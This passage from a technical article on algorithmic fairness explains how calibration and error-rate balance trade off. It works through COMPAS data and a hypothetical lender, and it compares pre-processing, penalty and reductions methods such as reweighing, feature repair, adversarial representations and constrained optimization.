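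The total is also a net figure. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 members with a score of 0.3 and 500 with a score of 0.7. At 0.3, 20% of group A and 40% of group B repay; at 0.7, 80% of A and 60% of B do. The score is globally calibrated and the base rates are equal, so the total is zero. Yet at each score, the groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points. Repayers in A score 0.08 higher on average than repayers in B, and defaulters in A score 0.08 lower than defaulters in B. Each violation is offset by an equal one in the opposite direction. Elzayn and Goldin don't claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable. A regulator who objects to them could limit the largest violation or the sum of the absolute violations.

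### ProPublica's counts

The identity also applies to yes-or-no predictions once they are converted to scores. Each flagged person's score is the overall positive predictive value, and each unflagged person's score is the overall share of unflagged people who have the outcome. These scores are globally calibrated by construction. In ProPublica's original file, with black and white defendants pooled, the score is 0.619 for flagged defendants and 0.318 for unflagged defendants.

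The derived scores have a Brier score of 0.2262. Black defendants make up 66.3% of the people with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one, so Q is 0.1163 and the total is about 0.0263. It has four components:

| Gap between black and white defendants | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 3.8 points | 0.0997 | 0.0038 |
| Share of unflagged people with a new arrest | 6.1 points | 0.1268 | 0.0078 |
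| True positive rate | 19.7 points | 0.0313 | 0.0062 |
| False positive rate | 21.4 points | 0.0398 | 0.0085 |

Northpointe's gaps in predictive values contribute 0.0116, or 44% of the total, and ProPublica's gaps in error rates contribute 0.0147. The error-rate gaps are much larger, but they carry small weights because a flag changes the derived score by only 0.30. A flag that separated the two outcomes better would give the same error-rate gaps more weight.

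If COMPAS had flagged white defendants at the black group's error rates, as in the earlier hypothetical, the error-rate component would be zero. The total would rise slightly, to 0.0268, because the flags would be less informative overall, and it would consist entirely of differences in predictive values. The gap among flagged people would be the 12 points already calculated, and the gap among unflagged people would grow from 6 points to 10. Accuracy would fall from 65% to 63%.

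A compromise could also make all four gaps equal, at about 9 points with the weights in the table. This is approximate because the weights shift somewhat when the flags change, but it suggests that a tool about as informative as COMPAS could keep all four gaps under 10 points, though not all under 5.

### What fairness methods did to the total

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets, comparing black and white defendants in COMPAS, men and women in Adult (where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000), and age groups in German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting models without the group variable, adding features step by step, and recalibrated each model globally. As the models improved, M + I fell roughly in line with the Brier score. The identity is a theorem, so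 this had to happen in a large enough sample, and the experiment mainly confirms that estimates from datasets of this size are good enough to use.

The more informative experiment applied existing fairness methods from two libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. These included reweighting the training data, imposing constraints during training for five criteria, and adjusting the finished predictions. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to lose accuracy, and when they did, the sum of the two violations grew.

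Elzayn and Goldin also added a penalty on imbalance to a logistic regression. As they increased the penalty, imbalance fell, miscalibration rose and their total grew. When they penalized imbalance for the positive class alone, which is similar to equal opportunity, the results varied by dataset. Imbalance for the negative class also shrank in some datasets, but in COMPAS it changed sign.

The identity depends on global calibration. It fails, for example, when the lender moves every score halfway to 0.5, one of the changes considered earlier. The imbalance halves, to 0.02, and M is zero because people with the same score still repay at the same rate in both groups, but the Brier score times Q is 0.0425. Halving the imbalance seems to require no miscalibration only because the new scores are wrong by the same amount in both groups. Elzayn and Goldin note that developers often impose global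 calibration after training, and that it may fail when the population changes. The identity also applies to only two groups at a time, and it inherits any bias in the recorded outcome.

### Outcomes with more than two values

When the outcome is a quantity such as income, the total is no longer proportional to the mean squared error. It becomes

M + I = Cov(E[G ∣ Y], Y − E[S ∣ Y]),

the covariance between group A's share at each level of the outcome and the average prediction error at that level. Errors that have no such association with group membership don't count towards the total, so an improvement in accuracy can leave the total unchanged or even increase it.

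Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the impossibility does not hold. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the lower or upper half, and it predicts 0.25 or 0.75 accordingly. Group A makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are far apart, at 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictions are imperfect. Still, the predictions are calibrated within groups, because both groups have the same average outcome within each half, and the prediction equals that average. They are also balanced, because people with the same outcome get the same prediction whichever group they are in. For example, everyone with an outcome of 0.6 gets 0.75.

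This depends on an abrupt jump in the predictions at the midpoint. The impossibility holds again if group A's share only rises or only falls with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin describe the second condition as a form of reversion to the mean. Whether a model meets it depends on modelling choices such as regularization, which discourages extreme predictions.

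### Keeping calibration exact

A court or lender may require perfect calibration within groups. M is then zero and the total is all imbalance, but the developer can still choose how to divide it between the two outcomes. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) analyzed this choice in *On Fairness and Calibration*.

They extend the error rates to scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 − S among people with it. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate p,

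generalized FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalized FPR.

This is Kleinberg and colleagues' equation in another form. On a graph of the two rates, every calibrated score for a group falls on one straight line. The line runs from perfect prediction, where both rates are zero, to the uninformative score that gives everybody the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet only at perfect prediction.

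Equalizing one of the rates is easier, because it only requires a point on each line at the same height. If the developer cannot improve the score of the group with the higher error rate, the only way to equalize is to make the other group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. They choose a random share α of the better-off group and replace those people's scores with the group's base rate:

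α = (rate in the worse-off group − rate in the better-off group) / (rate under the base-rate score − rate in the better-off group),

where the base-rate score is that of the better-off group.

Suppose the lender had a better model, with generalized false negative rates of 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Giving everyone in A the base rate of 0.6 as a score would raise A's rate to 0.40, so α is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20), or one half. Half of group A's applicants would receive a score of 0.6 regardless of their income or credit history. Both groups would then have a generalized false negative rate of 0.30, and the scores would still be calibrated. But the gap in generalized false positive rates would grow from 0.10 to 0.25, and the Brier score in group A would rise from 0.12 to 0.18.

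A different method could choose the affected people less arbitrarily, but Pleiss and colleagues prove that it would make at least as many errors if calibration must hold and the original scores can't be improved. They call their own solution "fundamentally unsatisfactory", partly because most practitioners would object to coin tosses in medicine or criminal justice. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes replacing the coin tosses with a separate information budget for each group. This method can also combine calibration with one equal error rate.

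Sometimes even withholding every score in one group doesn't raise its error rate enough to match the other's. With the lender's original scores, the generalized false negative rate is 0.50 in group B, but a calibrated score can't raise it above 0.40 in group A. Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle with COMPAS in their 2017 experiments. To match the generalized false positive rate of black defendants, the score for white defendants would have had to be worse than an uninformative one. On Adult, they could equalize the generalized false negative rates of men and women, but this widened the gap in false positives. The constraint did little damage only on a heart disease dataset, where the two age groups already had almost equal weighted sums of false positive and false negative rates. The 2026 experiments by Elzayn and Goldin, which covered many more methods, also found that reducing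 one violation tended to increase another.

Improving the predictions for the worse-off group narrows the error gap without requiring miscalibration. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting more data or better features on black defendants to reduce the errors in predictions about them.

### A calibrated score with equal error rates in the decisions

Scores can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. Petersen and colleagues think that many readers of the impossibility theorems have missed this. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the exact condition. Decisions can come from a single cutoff on some score calibrated within groups if, in every group, the outcome rate is at least as high as the cutoff among flagged people and below it among unflagged people.

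COMPAS with equalized error rates would meet this condition. In the hypothetical version above, 63% of flagged black defendants and 51% of flagged white defendants have a new arrest, compared with 35% and 25% of unflagged ones. A developer could use these four percentages as the scores, which would be calibrated within each group. Any cutoff between 0.35 and 0.51 would then produce the same error rates for both groups. The identity would still hold, with its total made up entirely of imbalance. A judge who read the scores instead of following the cutoff would see that white defendants with no new arrest had lower scores on average than black ones. The scores would also distinguish only two levels of risk in each group.

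### How often small violations are enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few practitioners demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how much becomes possible with some slack. They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If the base rates differ by d and each of the three may differ by up to γ, the share of all conceivable pairs of error rates that satisfies the constraints is

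4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With base rates 20 points apart and a slack of 5 points, that is 75%. The figure is less encouraging than it seems, because it counts every point on a square, including those for tools that are wrong about almost everybody, and doesn't show whether a model can reach a given point with the available features.

Replacing accuracy with positive predictive value makes the constraints harder to satisfy and rules out a simple formula, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions on a grid. They found 3,640 with no slack, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with 10 points of slack. With 5 points of slack, they found many solutions as long as the two base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

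They then used real data on school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan and diabetes in Bangladesh, and from US census records. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a group attribute, they looked for a list of people to flag that kept the ratio between groups within 0.8 to 1.2 for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. They used ratios because a permitted difference of 5 percentage points would accept false positive rates of 0.2% in one group and 4% in another. In 15 combinations a suitable list existed at every length they tried, in 14 only at some lengths, and in 3 at none.

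The result depended on more than the size of the base-rate difference. For the Ukrainian language exam, base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys made every list length infeasible. For long commutes in New York, racial groups with base rates from 49% to 69% allowed lists of 5% to 55% of the population. By Chouldechova's identity, if the other two measures were equal, the false positive rates would differ by a factor of about 2.7 for the exam and 2.4 for the commuters. These factors are similar, but the commuters' higher base rates leave far more room to vary the other two measures. A short list of commuters misses most of the people with the outcome in every group, so the false negative rates are all close to 1 and their ratios are almost certain to pass. The same applies to the diabetes data, where base rates of 90% and 45% still allowed lists of 5% to 10%.

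A more serious limitation is that Bell and colleagues chose the lists with an optimizer that knew everyone's outcome. They capped the positive predictive value at 70% to imitate an imperfect model, but the optimizer could still pick exactly as many correct and incorrect cases from each group as the constraints required. A real model's errors depend on its features. The experiment therefore proves that suitable lists exist, but not how to find a model that produces one. Elzayn and Goldin's later identity supports Bell and colleagues' finding that better predictions make the criteria easier to combine, because better predictions leave a smaller total to distribute.

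*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents FAIM, a method that adjusts scores towards a user-specified mixture of calibration within groups and the two balance conditions. FAIM uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. If the adjusted score is globally calibrated, the identity limits which mixtures are attainable.

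### Estimating miscalibration in small groups

All these calculations treat outcome rates as known. In practice, a developer estimates calibration by grouping people with similar scores into bins and comparing the average score in each bin with the share who have the outcome. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the absolute differences across the bins.

Chance alone makes this number positive. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains people who score 0.5. The observed share of them who have the predicted outcome will typically miss 50% by 0.8 percentage points if the bin holds 2,500 people, and by about 8 points if it holds 25. Absolute differences cannot cancel, so the error accumulates over the bins, and a minority group with a hundredth of the data can appear ten times as badly calibrated as the majority even when the score is perfectly calibrated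 for both. Petersen and colleagues point out that fairness audits are especially prone to this bias because they routinely compare groups of different sizes.

Corrected estimators square the difference in each bin and subtract the amount expected from sampling noise. Giving every bin the same number of people, instead of the same range of scores, reduces the bias further. The number of bins also matters, because many bins leave few people in each, while a few wide ones can hide miscalibration by averaging over it. One method that Petersen and colleagues review uses the largest number of bins for which the outcome rate still rises from each bin to the next. They also propose a calibration measure that depends less on sample size.

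Elzayn and Goldin's M largely avoids this problem because it keeps the sign of each difference, so chance deviations tend to cancel. Real deviations in opposite directions also cancel, so an auditor has to examine the bins separately to detect them, with fewer people in each.

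## Constraints imposed before training: altered data and representations

A developer can impose a fairness constraint before training by changing the training data. Deleting the group variable is rarely enough, because other features often reveal it. The main methods instead change each record's weight, outcome label, or features. Whoever later trains a model on the altered data can use any algorithm, but the model can learn only from the information that remains.

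### Reweighing, resampling and relabelling

Reweighing, a method of Kamiran and Calders, attaches a weight to each training record and leaves its features and outcome alone. A record from group g with outcome y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

A record's weight is the expected number of records with its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For the hypothetical lender, the expected numbers are 500 repayers and 500 defaulters in each group. Group A has 600 repayers, who each get a weight of 500/600, or 0.83, and 400 defaulters, who each get 500/400, or 1.25. In group B, repayers get 1.25 and defaulters get 0.83. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50%, so a model trained on the weighted data can no longer learn that one group repays more often than the other.

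A model trained on the weighted records can still learn from any feature that differs between the groups. Suppose the lender trains a second model on these records, with the original score as its only input. The scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.24, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.76. Everybody stays on the same side of 0.5, so the 40-point gap in approval rates remains. If the second model also takes each person's group as an input, it predicts that people with an original score of 0.6 repay 50% of the time in group A and 69% of the time in group B, although the true rate is 60% in both. The approval gap then shrinks to 10 points, but only because reweighing makes the scores too low for group A and too high for group B.

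Resampling, in which the developer copies or drops records in proportion to the weights, has much the same effect. It is useful because some algorithms, such as k-nearest neighbours, cannot use weights without considerable modification (Sohn, Lin and Song, *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, 2026). Other methods add synthetic records, which can disturb relationships that the developer did not mean to change. Xiao, Xue and colleagues tested two of these methods, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, on datasets with two sensitive attributes each (*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, 2025). When they used either method to reduce bias on one attribute, such as sex, the gap in favourable predictions on the other, such as race, roughly doubled on average.

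Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes, usually as few as possible. The lender could record 100 of group A's repayers as defaulters and 100 of group B's defaulters as repayers, which again brings both base rates to 50%. A model that fits these outcomes will underestimate repayment in group A by 10 percentage points on average and overestimate it in group B by the same amount. A later user can ignore weights, but can't tell from the data alone which outcomes were changed.

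### Repairing features to within-group percentiles

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, keep the outcomes and rewrite the features. They ask whether anyone could predict a person's group from the remaining features. If nobody can, a model trained on those features cannot approve the groups at different rates. Their repair of a numeric feature has three steps:

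1. Rank each person within their own group.
2. At each rank, find the value of the feature in every group and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give that median to everyone at that rank.

Feldman and colleagues give an invented example in which women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive an adjusted score of 625. A model trained on the adjusted scores can still learn that people who rank higher within their group do better, but not that women have higher scores than men. Feldman and colleagues compare this to a Texas rule that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the state university, with schools as the groups.

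Because they repair each feature separately, a model might still detect the group from a combination of features if those features correlate differently in the two groups. The method also requires ordered values, so in their experiments they discarded unordered categorical features, along with any predictive information these contained.

The lender can apply the same repair directly to its scores. It ranks people with equal scores in random order.

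| Rank within the group, from the bottom | Original score in A | Original score in B | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10–30% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 30–40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40–60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 70–90% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 90–100% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The original scores are calibrated, so the middle columns also give the share of people who repay. For example, 60% of people in group A with a repaired score of 0.5 repay, compared with 40% in group B.

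Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which moves each value only part of the way. The next table compares a half repair and a full repair with reweighing. The calibration error is the average distance between a person's score and the repayment rate of people in the same group with that score. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

| Scores | Calibration error within groups | Brier score | Approval gap | Accuracy |
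|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.200 | 40 points | 70% |
| Reweighed, model doesn't know the group | 0.03 | 0.201 | 40 points | 70% |
| Reweighed, model knows the group | 0.08 | 0.207 | 10 points | 67% |
| Half repair | 0.05 | 0.2035 | 30 points | 69% |
| Full repair | 0.10 | 0.214 | 0 points | 66% |

The half repair adds only a quarter as much to the Brier score as the full repair, because the loss grows with the square of the change, but it also closes only a quarter of the approval gap. The full repair equalizes approval rates at every cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, its 66% accuracy is the highest that any rule with equal approval rates can reach with the original scores, so it loses no more accuracy than demographic parity requires. The full repair worsens calibration, but it preserves the ranking within each group, so the AUC within groups is still 0.725.

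The repaired scores remain globally calibrated, so Elzayn and Goldin's identity applies to them. Their miscalibration, M in the identity, is 0.05, the same as if the lender had given everyone a score of 0.5. M always equals the covariance of outcome and group when a score is globally calibrated and has the same distribution in both groups, so a better model could not reduce it. The imbalance also reverses slightly, with repayers now averaging 0.56 in group A and 0.59 in group B.

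Anyone who knows an applicant's group and the conversion table can undo the repair. In group A, for instance, a repaired score of 0.4 or 0.5 always comes from an original 0.6. Someone with a file of groups, repaired scores and repayments doesn't need the table, because a new model trained on that file would learn the correct rates for each group.

### Learned representations and adversarial removal

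A learned representation replaces the original features with new ones, and anyone who receives only the new features loses whatever information they omit. Zemel and colleagues introduced the best-known early version in 2013. Their method assigns each person, with some probability, to each of a small number of prototypes, which are artificial typical cases. Training balances three aims: members of both groups should be equally likely to be assigned to each prototype, the prototypes should allow a reasonably accurate reconstruction of the original features, and they should predict the outcome. A later model that receives only the prototype probabilities cannot learn distinctions between people that this representation does not preserve, whether or not those distinctions were related to the group.

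In adversarial removal, an encoder turns the features into a representation, from which a predictor estimates the outcome and an adversary estimates the group. The developer trains the encoder to improve the predictor's accuracy and reduce the adversary's. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, tried this on the Adult dataset, predicting high incomes while hiding sex from the adversary. They trained all three parts together, so their experiment is partly in-processing, although a developer could then freeze the encoder and pass on its output.

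| Weight on defeating the adversary | Overall error | Gap in predicted high incomes | Men's error plus women's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

Most of the gap disappeared with less than one percentage point of additional error. Narrowing it by a final 0.4 points added another 3.5 points of error. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been wrong about 25% of the time, so the heaviest weight eliminated roughly half of the ordinary network's advantage over that baseline. An adversary of limited capacity can also miss information that a stronger model would find, which is why Zhao and Gordon expect only approximate parity from such methods.

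The developer also has to choose which group information to remove. Hiding the group overall leads to demographic parity, and hiding it separately among people with the outcome and people without it leads to equalized odds. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that a representation that did both would be useless for prediction if base rates differ. In the lender's case, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay. Let a be the share of repayers with some value of the representation and b the share of defaulters with it. If the group is hidden separately among repayers and defaulters, each share is the same in both groups, so the value occurs in a share 0.6a + 0.4b of group A and 0.4a + 0.6b of group B. Hiding the group overall requires these two totals to be equal, which happens only if a = b. The value is then equally common among repayers and defaulters, so it doesn't help predict who will repay.

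Removing group information can also remove legitimate signals correlated with it. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) discuss a loan applicant's postcode, which correlates with race but may also indicate that the town's only large factory is about to close. Existing methods that rebuild data to model a fairer world typically block the postcode's influence if its role is in doubt. Zheng and colleagues propose estimating a hidden variable that is independent of race, here the local economy, and keeping only that part of the postcode's signal.

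### The least possible error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon also proved that some of the loss is unavoidable. If decisions satisfy demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must sum to at least the difference between their base rates:

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|,

where p_A and p_B are the base rates. The proof is short.

1. A correct decision adds equally to a group's approval rate and to its base rate. The two rates can therefore differ by no more than the group's error rate.
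2. Let q be the approval rate that both groups share. The error is then at least |p_A − q| in group A and at least |p_B − q| in group B.
3. The distances from q to the two base rates cannot sum to less than the distance between the base rates.

With base rates of 60% and 40%, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 20 percentage points. A lender with perfect foresight could reach this minimum by approving 500 people in each group, turning away 100 repayers in A and lending to 100 defaulters in B. The lender with the real model had error rates of 30% in each group before the repair and has 36% and 32% afterwards, a sum of 68 points. The bound matters most for very accurate models, and the actual loss for a mediocre one depends on its scores.

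If the two groups' approval rates may differ by some amount, the minimum sum of their error rates falls by the same amount. In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. The minimum for the network with a 3.2-point gap in approval rates was therefore 16.5 points, and its error rates summed to 29.5 points.

The proof does not refer to training data or representations, so the bound applies equally to constraints that a developer imposes during or after training. It is therefore no reason to prefer one stage over another. The bound also weights the two groups equally whatever their size, so a model can have a low overall error while a small minority bears most of the unavoidable mistakes.

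### Altering the data for one known task

Full repair and group-blind representations are meant to make the features independent of the group. Sohn and colleagues argue that fair prediction requires less than this. A model's output depends on its features, so it can't be more strongly associated with the group than they are, and the association may be much weaker. A developer who knows the prediction task can leave harmless group differences in the features and keep the accuracy they support.

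The method trains a transformation of the data together with a provisional model. At each step, the provisional model learns to predict the outcome from the transformed records. The method then adjusts the transformation to keep those predictions accurate while weakening their association with group membership, within a limit on how much each feature may change. The developer can also allow some changes to the recorded outcomes. After training, the developer gives the transformed data to other people, who can fit any model to it.

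Sohn and colleagues tested this method on the Adult dataset and two tasks from recent US census surveys, with five kinds of downstream model. Overall, it kept slightly more AUC at a given level of demographic parity than reweighing, FairRR (which randomizes some of the outcomes), and two methods that generate or blend records. The advantage varied by model, as reweighing did well with gradient boosting but worse with the others, and FairRR failed badly with k-nearest neighbours.

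Performance still fell considerably on the hardest task, predicting who has public health insurance, where the groups were people with and without a disability. With outcomes unchanged, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.725 on the original data to 0.715 on data transformed with the smallest budget, 0.674 with the middle one and 0.658 with the largest. A random forest's AUC fell from 0.727 to 0.678 with the largest budget but did not fall with the smallest. Sohn and colleagues also tried altering some outcomes, in the test data as well as the training data. Measured against these altered outcomes, the neural network's AUC rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, but they acknowledge that training on such outcomes makes predictions of the real ones worse.

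They also compared their method with in-processing, which achieved slightly better trade-offs between AUC and fairness, as one would expect from Barocas and colleagues' argument for constraints at training time.

### Changing the recorded group

Xiao and colleagues report much smaller losses from a method they call correlation tuning. It records some members of the advantaged group who have the favourable outcome as members of the other group, until group and outcome are uncorrelated. Features and outcomes stay the same. The lender would have to record 200 of group A's 600 repayers as members of B, which would leave 400 repayers and 400 defaulters in A and 600 of each in B. A second version of the method searches for the number of changes that gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness.

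The method was tested with six kinds of model on ten tasks, one for each of two sensitive attributes in five datasets. Its second version reduced the gap between groups in favourable predictions by 47% on average and the gap in true positive rates by 51%. For a logistic regression on Adult, the true positive rate for women rose from 18% to 36%, and the gap between that rate and men's shrank from 27 percentage points to 2, while accuracy dropped from 82% to 81%. In the other tests, accuracy mostly stayed within a percentage point of its original value.

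There are two reasons for caution about the experiment's results. It uses ProPublica's uncorrected COMPAS file, which inflates the recidivism rate to 45%. Also, the two gradient boosting models reach about 81% accuracy on COMPAS and 67% on a credit default dataset in the published results, while every other model shows roughly the reverse, so the entries for these two models are probably swapped. A swap would not affect the averages.

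More importantly, the gains depend on the model using group membership. All other features and outcomes stay the same, so a model trained without the group variable would learn the same thing as before. A model that uses it learns different repayment rates for people who are equally likely to repay. With the lender's altered records, it would give people with an original score of 0.6 the same false estimates as the reweighed model that used each person's group. Xiao and colleagues measure performance by accuracy, precision, recall and two related statistics, all of which depend only on the final yes-or-no predictions. Calibration within groups could therefore worsen considerably even though the losses they report are small.

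### What a data owner can enforce

Even when preprocessing is no more accurate than other methods, it can be used by organizations that control the data but not how models are trained on it. A statistical agency or a company that sells data has no control over its customers' training procedures or cutoffs, but Sohn and colleagues point out that it can build a fairness constraint into the data whether or not the later user is willing or able to add one. Preprocessing also suits an organization with an old system whose training procedure nobody can modify.

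How well the constraint survives depends on which model the later user trains and what data they add. Sohn and colleagues prove guarantees for models that are no more flexible than the provisional one and whose predictions don't jump abruptly between similar people. Gradient boosting breaks the second condition, and results were generally more consistent across models when they excluded it. The guarantees also no longer hold if the user adds data from elsewhere. In an experiment with photographs of faces, they compared their method with an earlier one, FAAP, which alters images to make one fixed classifier fairer. FAAP's altered images made that classifier's error rates more equal, but a smaller network trained on them showed no clear improvement. With their own method, the smaller network's violation of equalized odds fell by about two thirds, and its AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.973. An owner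 also needs to know what the data will be used for, since Lechner and colleagues have shown that no set of features can be fair for every later task.

A model trained on repaired data also needs repaired inputs, and both Feldman and colleagues' percentiles and Sohn and colleagues' transformation depend on each person's group. The lender would therefore have to ask new applicants which group they belong to and adjust their data before scoring them. The data owner would have to share the transformation with every user or process each new applicant's data itself.

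## Constraints imposed during training: penalties and constrained optimization

A developer who controls training can build the fairness criterion into the optimization without changing the data. How much accuracy and calibration the model loses depends on what training would have produced without the criterion, which is usually a model close to calibrated within groups.

### Why ordinary training favours calibration

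Ordinary training looks for the score with the lowest average loss, such as the Brier score, and ignores groups. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score with nearly the lowest possible loss must also be nearly calibrated within groups. Let L(f) be the average loss of score f, and L* the loss of the best score that anyone could build from the features and group membership together. Then

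calibration error within groups ≤ 4 × √((L(f) − L*)/κ),

where κ depends on the loss function and is 1 for squared error. The calibration error is the same average distance as for the repaired scores above.

For squared error, a short argument gives an even tighter bound, without the factor of 4:

1. The excess loss, L(f) − L*, equals the average squared distance between f and the best score.
2. Among people in one group with the same f, the outcome rate is the average of their best scores. On average, f is therefore no further from the outcome rate than from the best score.
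3. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance.

Suppose a model scores equal numbers of people from two groups at 0.6, and 70% of one group and 50% of the other repay. The excess loss in Brier score is only 0.01, but the calibration error is its square root, 0.10. Liu and colleagues show that this square-root relationship is unavoidable in the worst case. With n training records, the excess loss can shrink in proportion to 1/n while the calibration error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and no learning algorithm can do substantially better.

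Excess loss can come from too little data or from a model too simple to fit the true pattern. It can also come from features that don't reveal group membership, if people with the same features have different outcome rates in different groups. In 2018, Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset with and without the group variables. Without them, the scores were only slightly less calibrated by sex and race, presumably because the other features revealed enough about sex and race. Removing features or restricting the model's weights increased both the loss and the differences in outcome rates between groups at the same score.

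The same paper proves that a score with little excess loss must violate equalized odds when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. It measures the violation by how far the average score of each group's repayers, or defaulters, is from the average for all repayers, or all defaulters. This violation is at least

C × Q − 2 × √((L(f) − L*)/κ),

where Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, and C is the share of the outcome's variance that the best score leaves unexplained. For the hypothetical lender, Q is 0.10 and C is 0.200/0.25, or 0.8. Its original scores have no excess loss, so the violation must be at least 0.08, and it is exactly 0.08. On Adult, more training data improved calibration but did not reduce this violation.

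### Adding a penalty to the loss

The simplest way to impose a fairness criterion during training is to minimize

average loss + λ × R,

where R measures the violation and λ sets its weight. Most training algorithms need an R that changes smoothly with the scores, so developers often penalize differences in scores instead of decisions. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, compared either the average scores of each group and the whole population or their entire distributions. Comparing everyone's scores targets demographic parity. Comparing only people with the outcome targets equal opportunity, and comparing people with and without it separately targets equalized odds.

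Suppose the lender retrains its model with squared error as the loss and the squared difference between the groups' average scores as R. If the model's inputs include each applicant's group, the solution subtracts the same amount from every score in group A and adds it to every score in group B. A model whose only input is the original score can narrow the gap only by moving every score towards 0.5.

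| Model | λ | Gap in average scores | Calibration error within groups | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 20 points | 0 | 0.200 |
| Knows the group | 0.25 | 10 points | 0.05 | 0.2025 |
| Knows the group | 1 | 4 points | 0.08 | 0.206 |
| Doesn't know the group | 1.25 | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.2125 |
| Doesn't know the group | 5 | 4 points | 0.16 | 0.232 |

Halving the gap adds five times as much to the Brier score when the model doesn't take group membership as an input as when it does. The AUC within each group is still 0.725 in every row. With many features, a penalized model would also rely less on features whose values differ between groups, which changes the order of the scores and usually lowers the AUC.

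At a cutoff of 0.5, the penalty damages calibration without changing any decisions, so the approval gap is still 40 points in every row. At the profitable cutoff of 0.75, it changes decisions but doesn't improve them. With λ at 1.25, the model without group as an input scores nobody above 0.65, so the lender would make no loans and lose its profit of 100. Lowering the cutoff to 0.625 would recover the whole profit, but the lender would then make exactly the same loans as it did without the penalty.

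### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the decisions directly. Their method turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted records, so it works with any algorithm that accepts weights. It can be understood as a game between a learner, who chooses a classifier, and an opponent, who sets a price on each fairness violation. The learner wants to minimize errors plus charges, and the opponent wants to maximize them:

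1. The opponent sets the prices.
2. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total of errors and charges.
3. The opponent raises the price of any violation that exceeds the permitted slack and lowers the others.
4. They repeat this until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

The final product is a randomized classifier. For each decision, it picks one of the trained classifiers at random and uses its answer.

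For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the reductions method adds a penalty of δ for every loan approved in group A and a reward of the same size for every loan approved in group B. Refusing a repayer in A incurs a loss of 1 and approving that person incurs a loss of δ, so the record gets a weight equal to the difference, 1 − δ. A defaulter in A gets a weight of 1 + δ. In group B, repayers get 1 + δ and defaulters get 1 − δ. At δ = 0.2, these weights match those in Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, apart from a common factor. Reweighing fixes the weights in advance, whereas the reductions method keeps adjusting them until the decisions satisfy the constraint.

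Suppose the lender's model can use both the original score and group membership. The lender then approves applicants in group A with original scores above (1 + δ)/2 and applicants in group B with original scores above (1 − δ)/2. If δ is below 0.2, the lender still approves 70% of A and 30% of B. If δ is slightly above 0.2, the gap reverses, because the lender approves only the 40% of A who score 0.8 and the 60% of B who score 0.4 or more. Using the original rule a third of the time and the new one two thirds of the time equalizes the approval rates at 50%. Accuracy is then 66%, the same maximum that the full repair reached.

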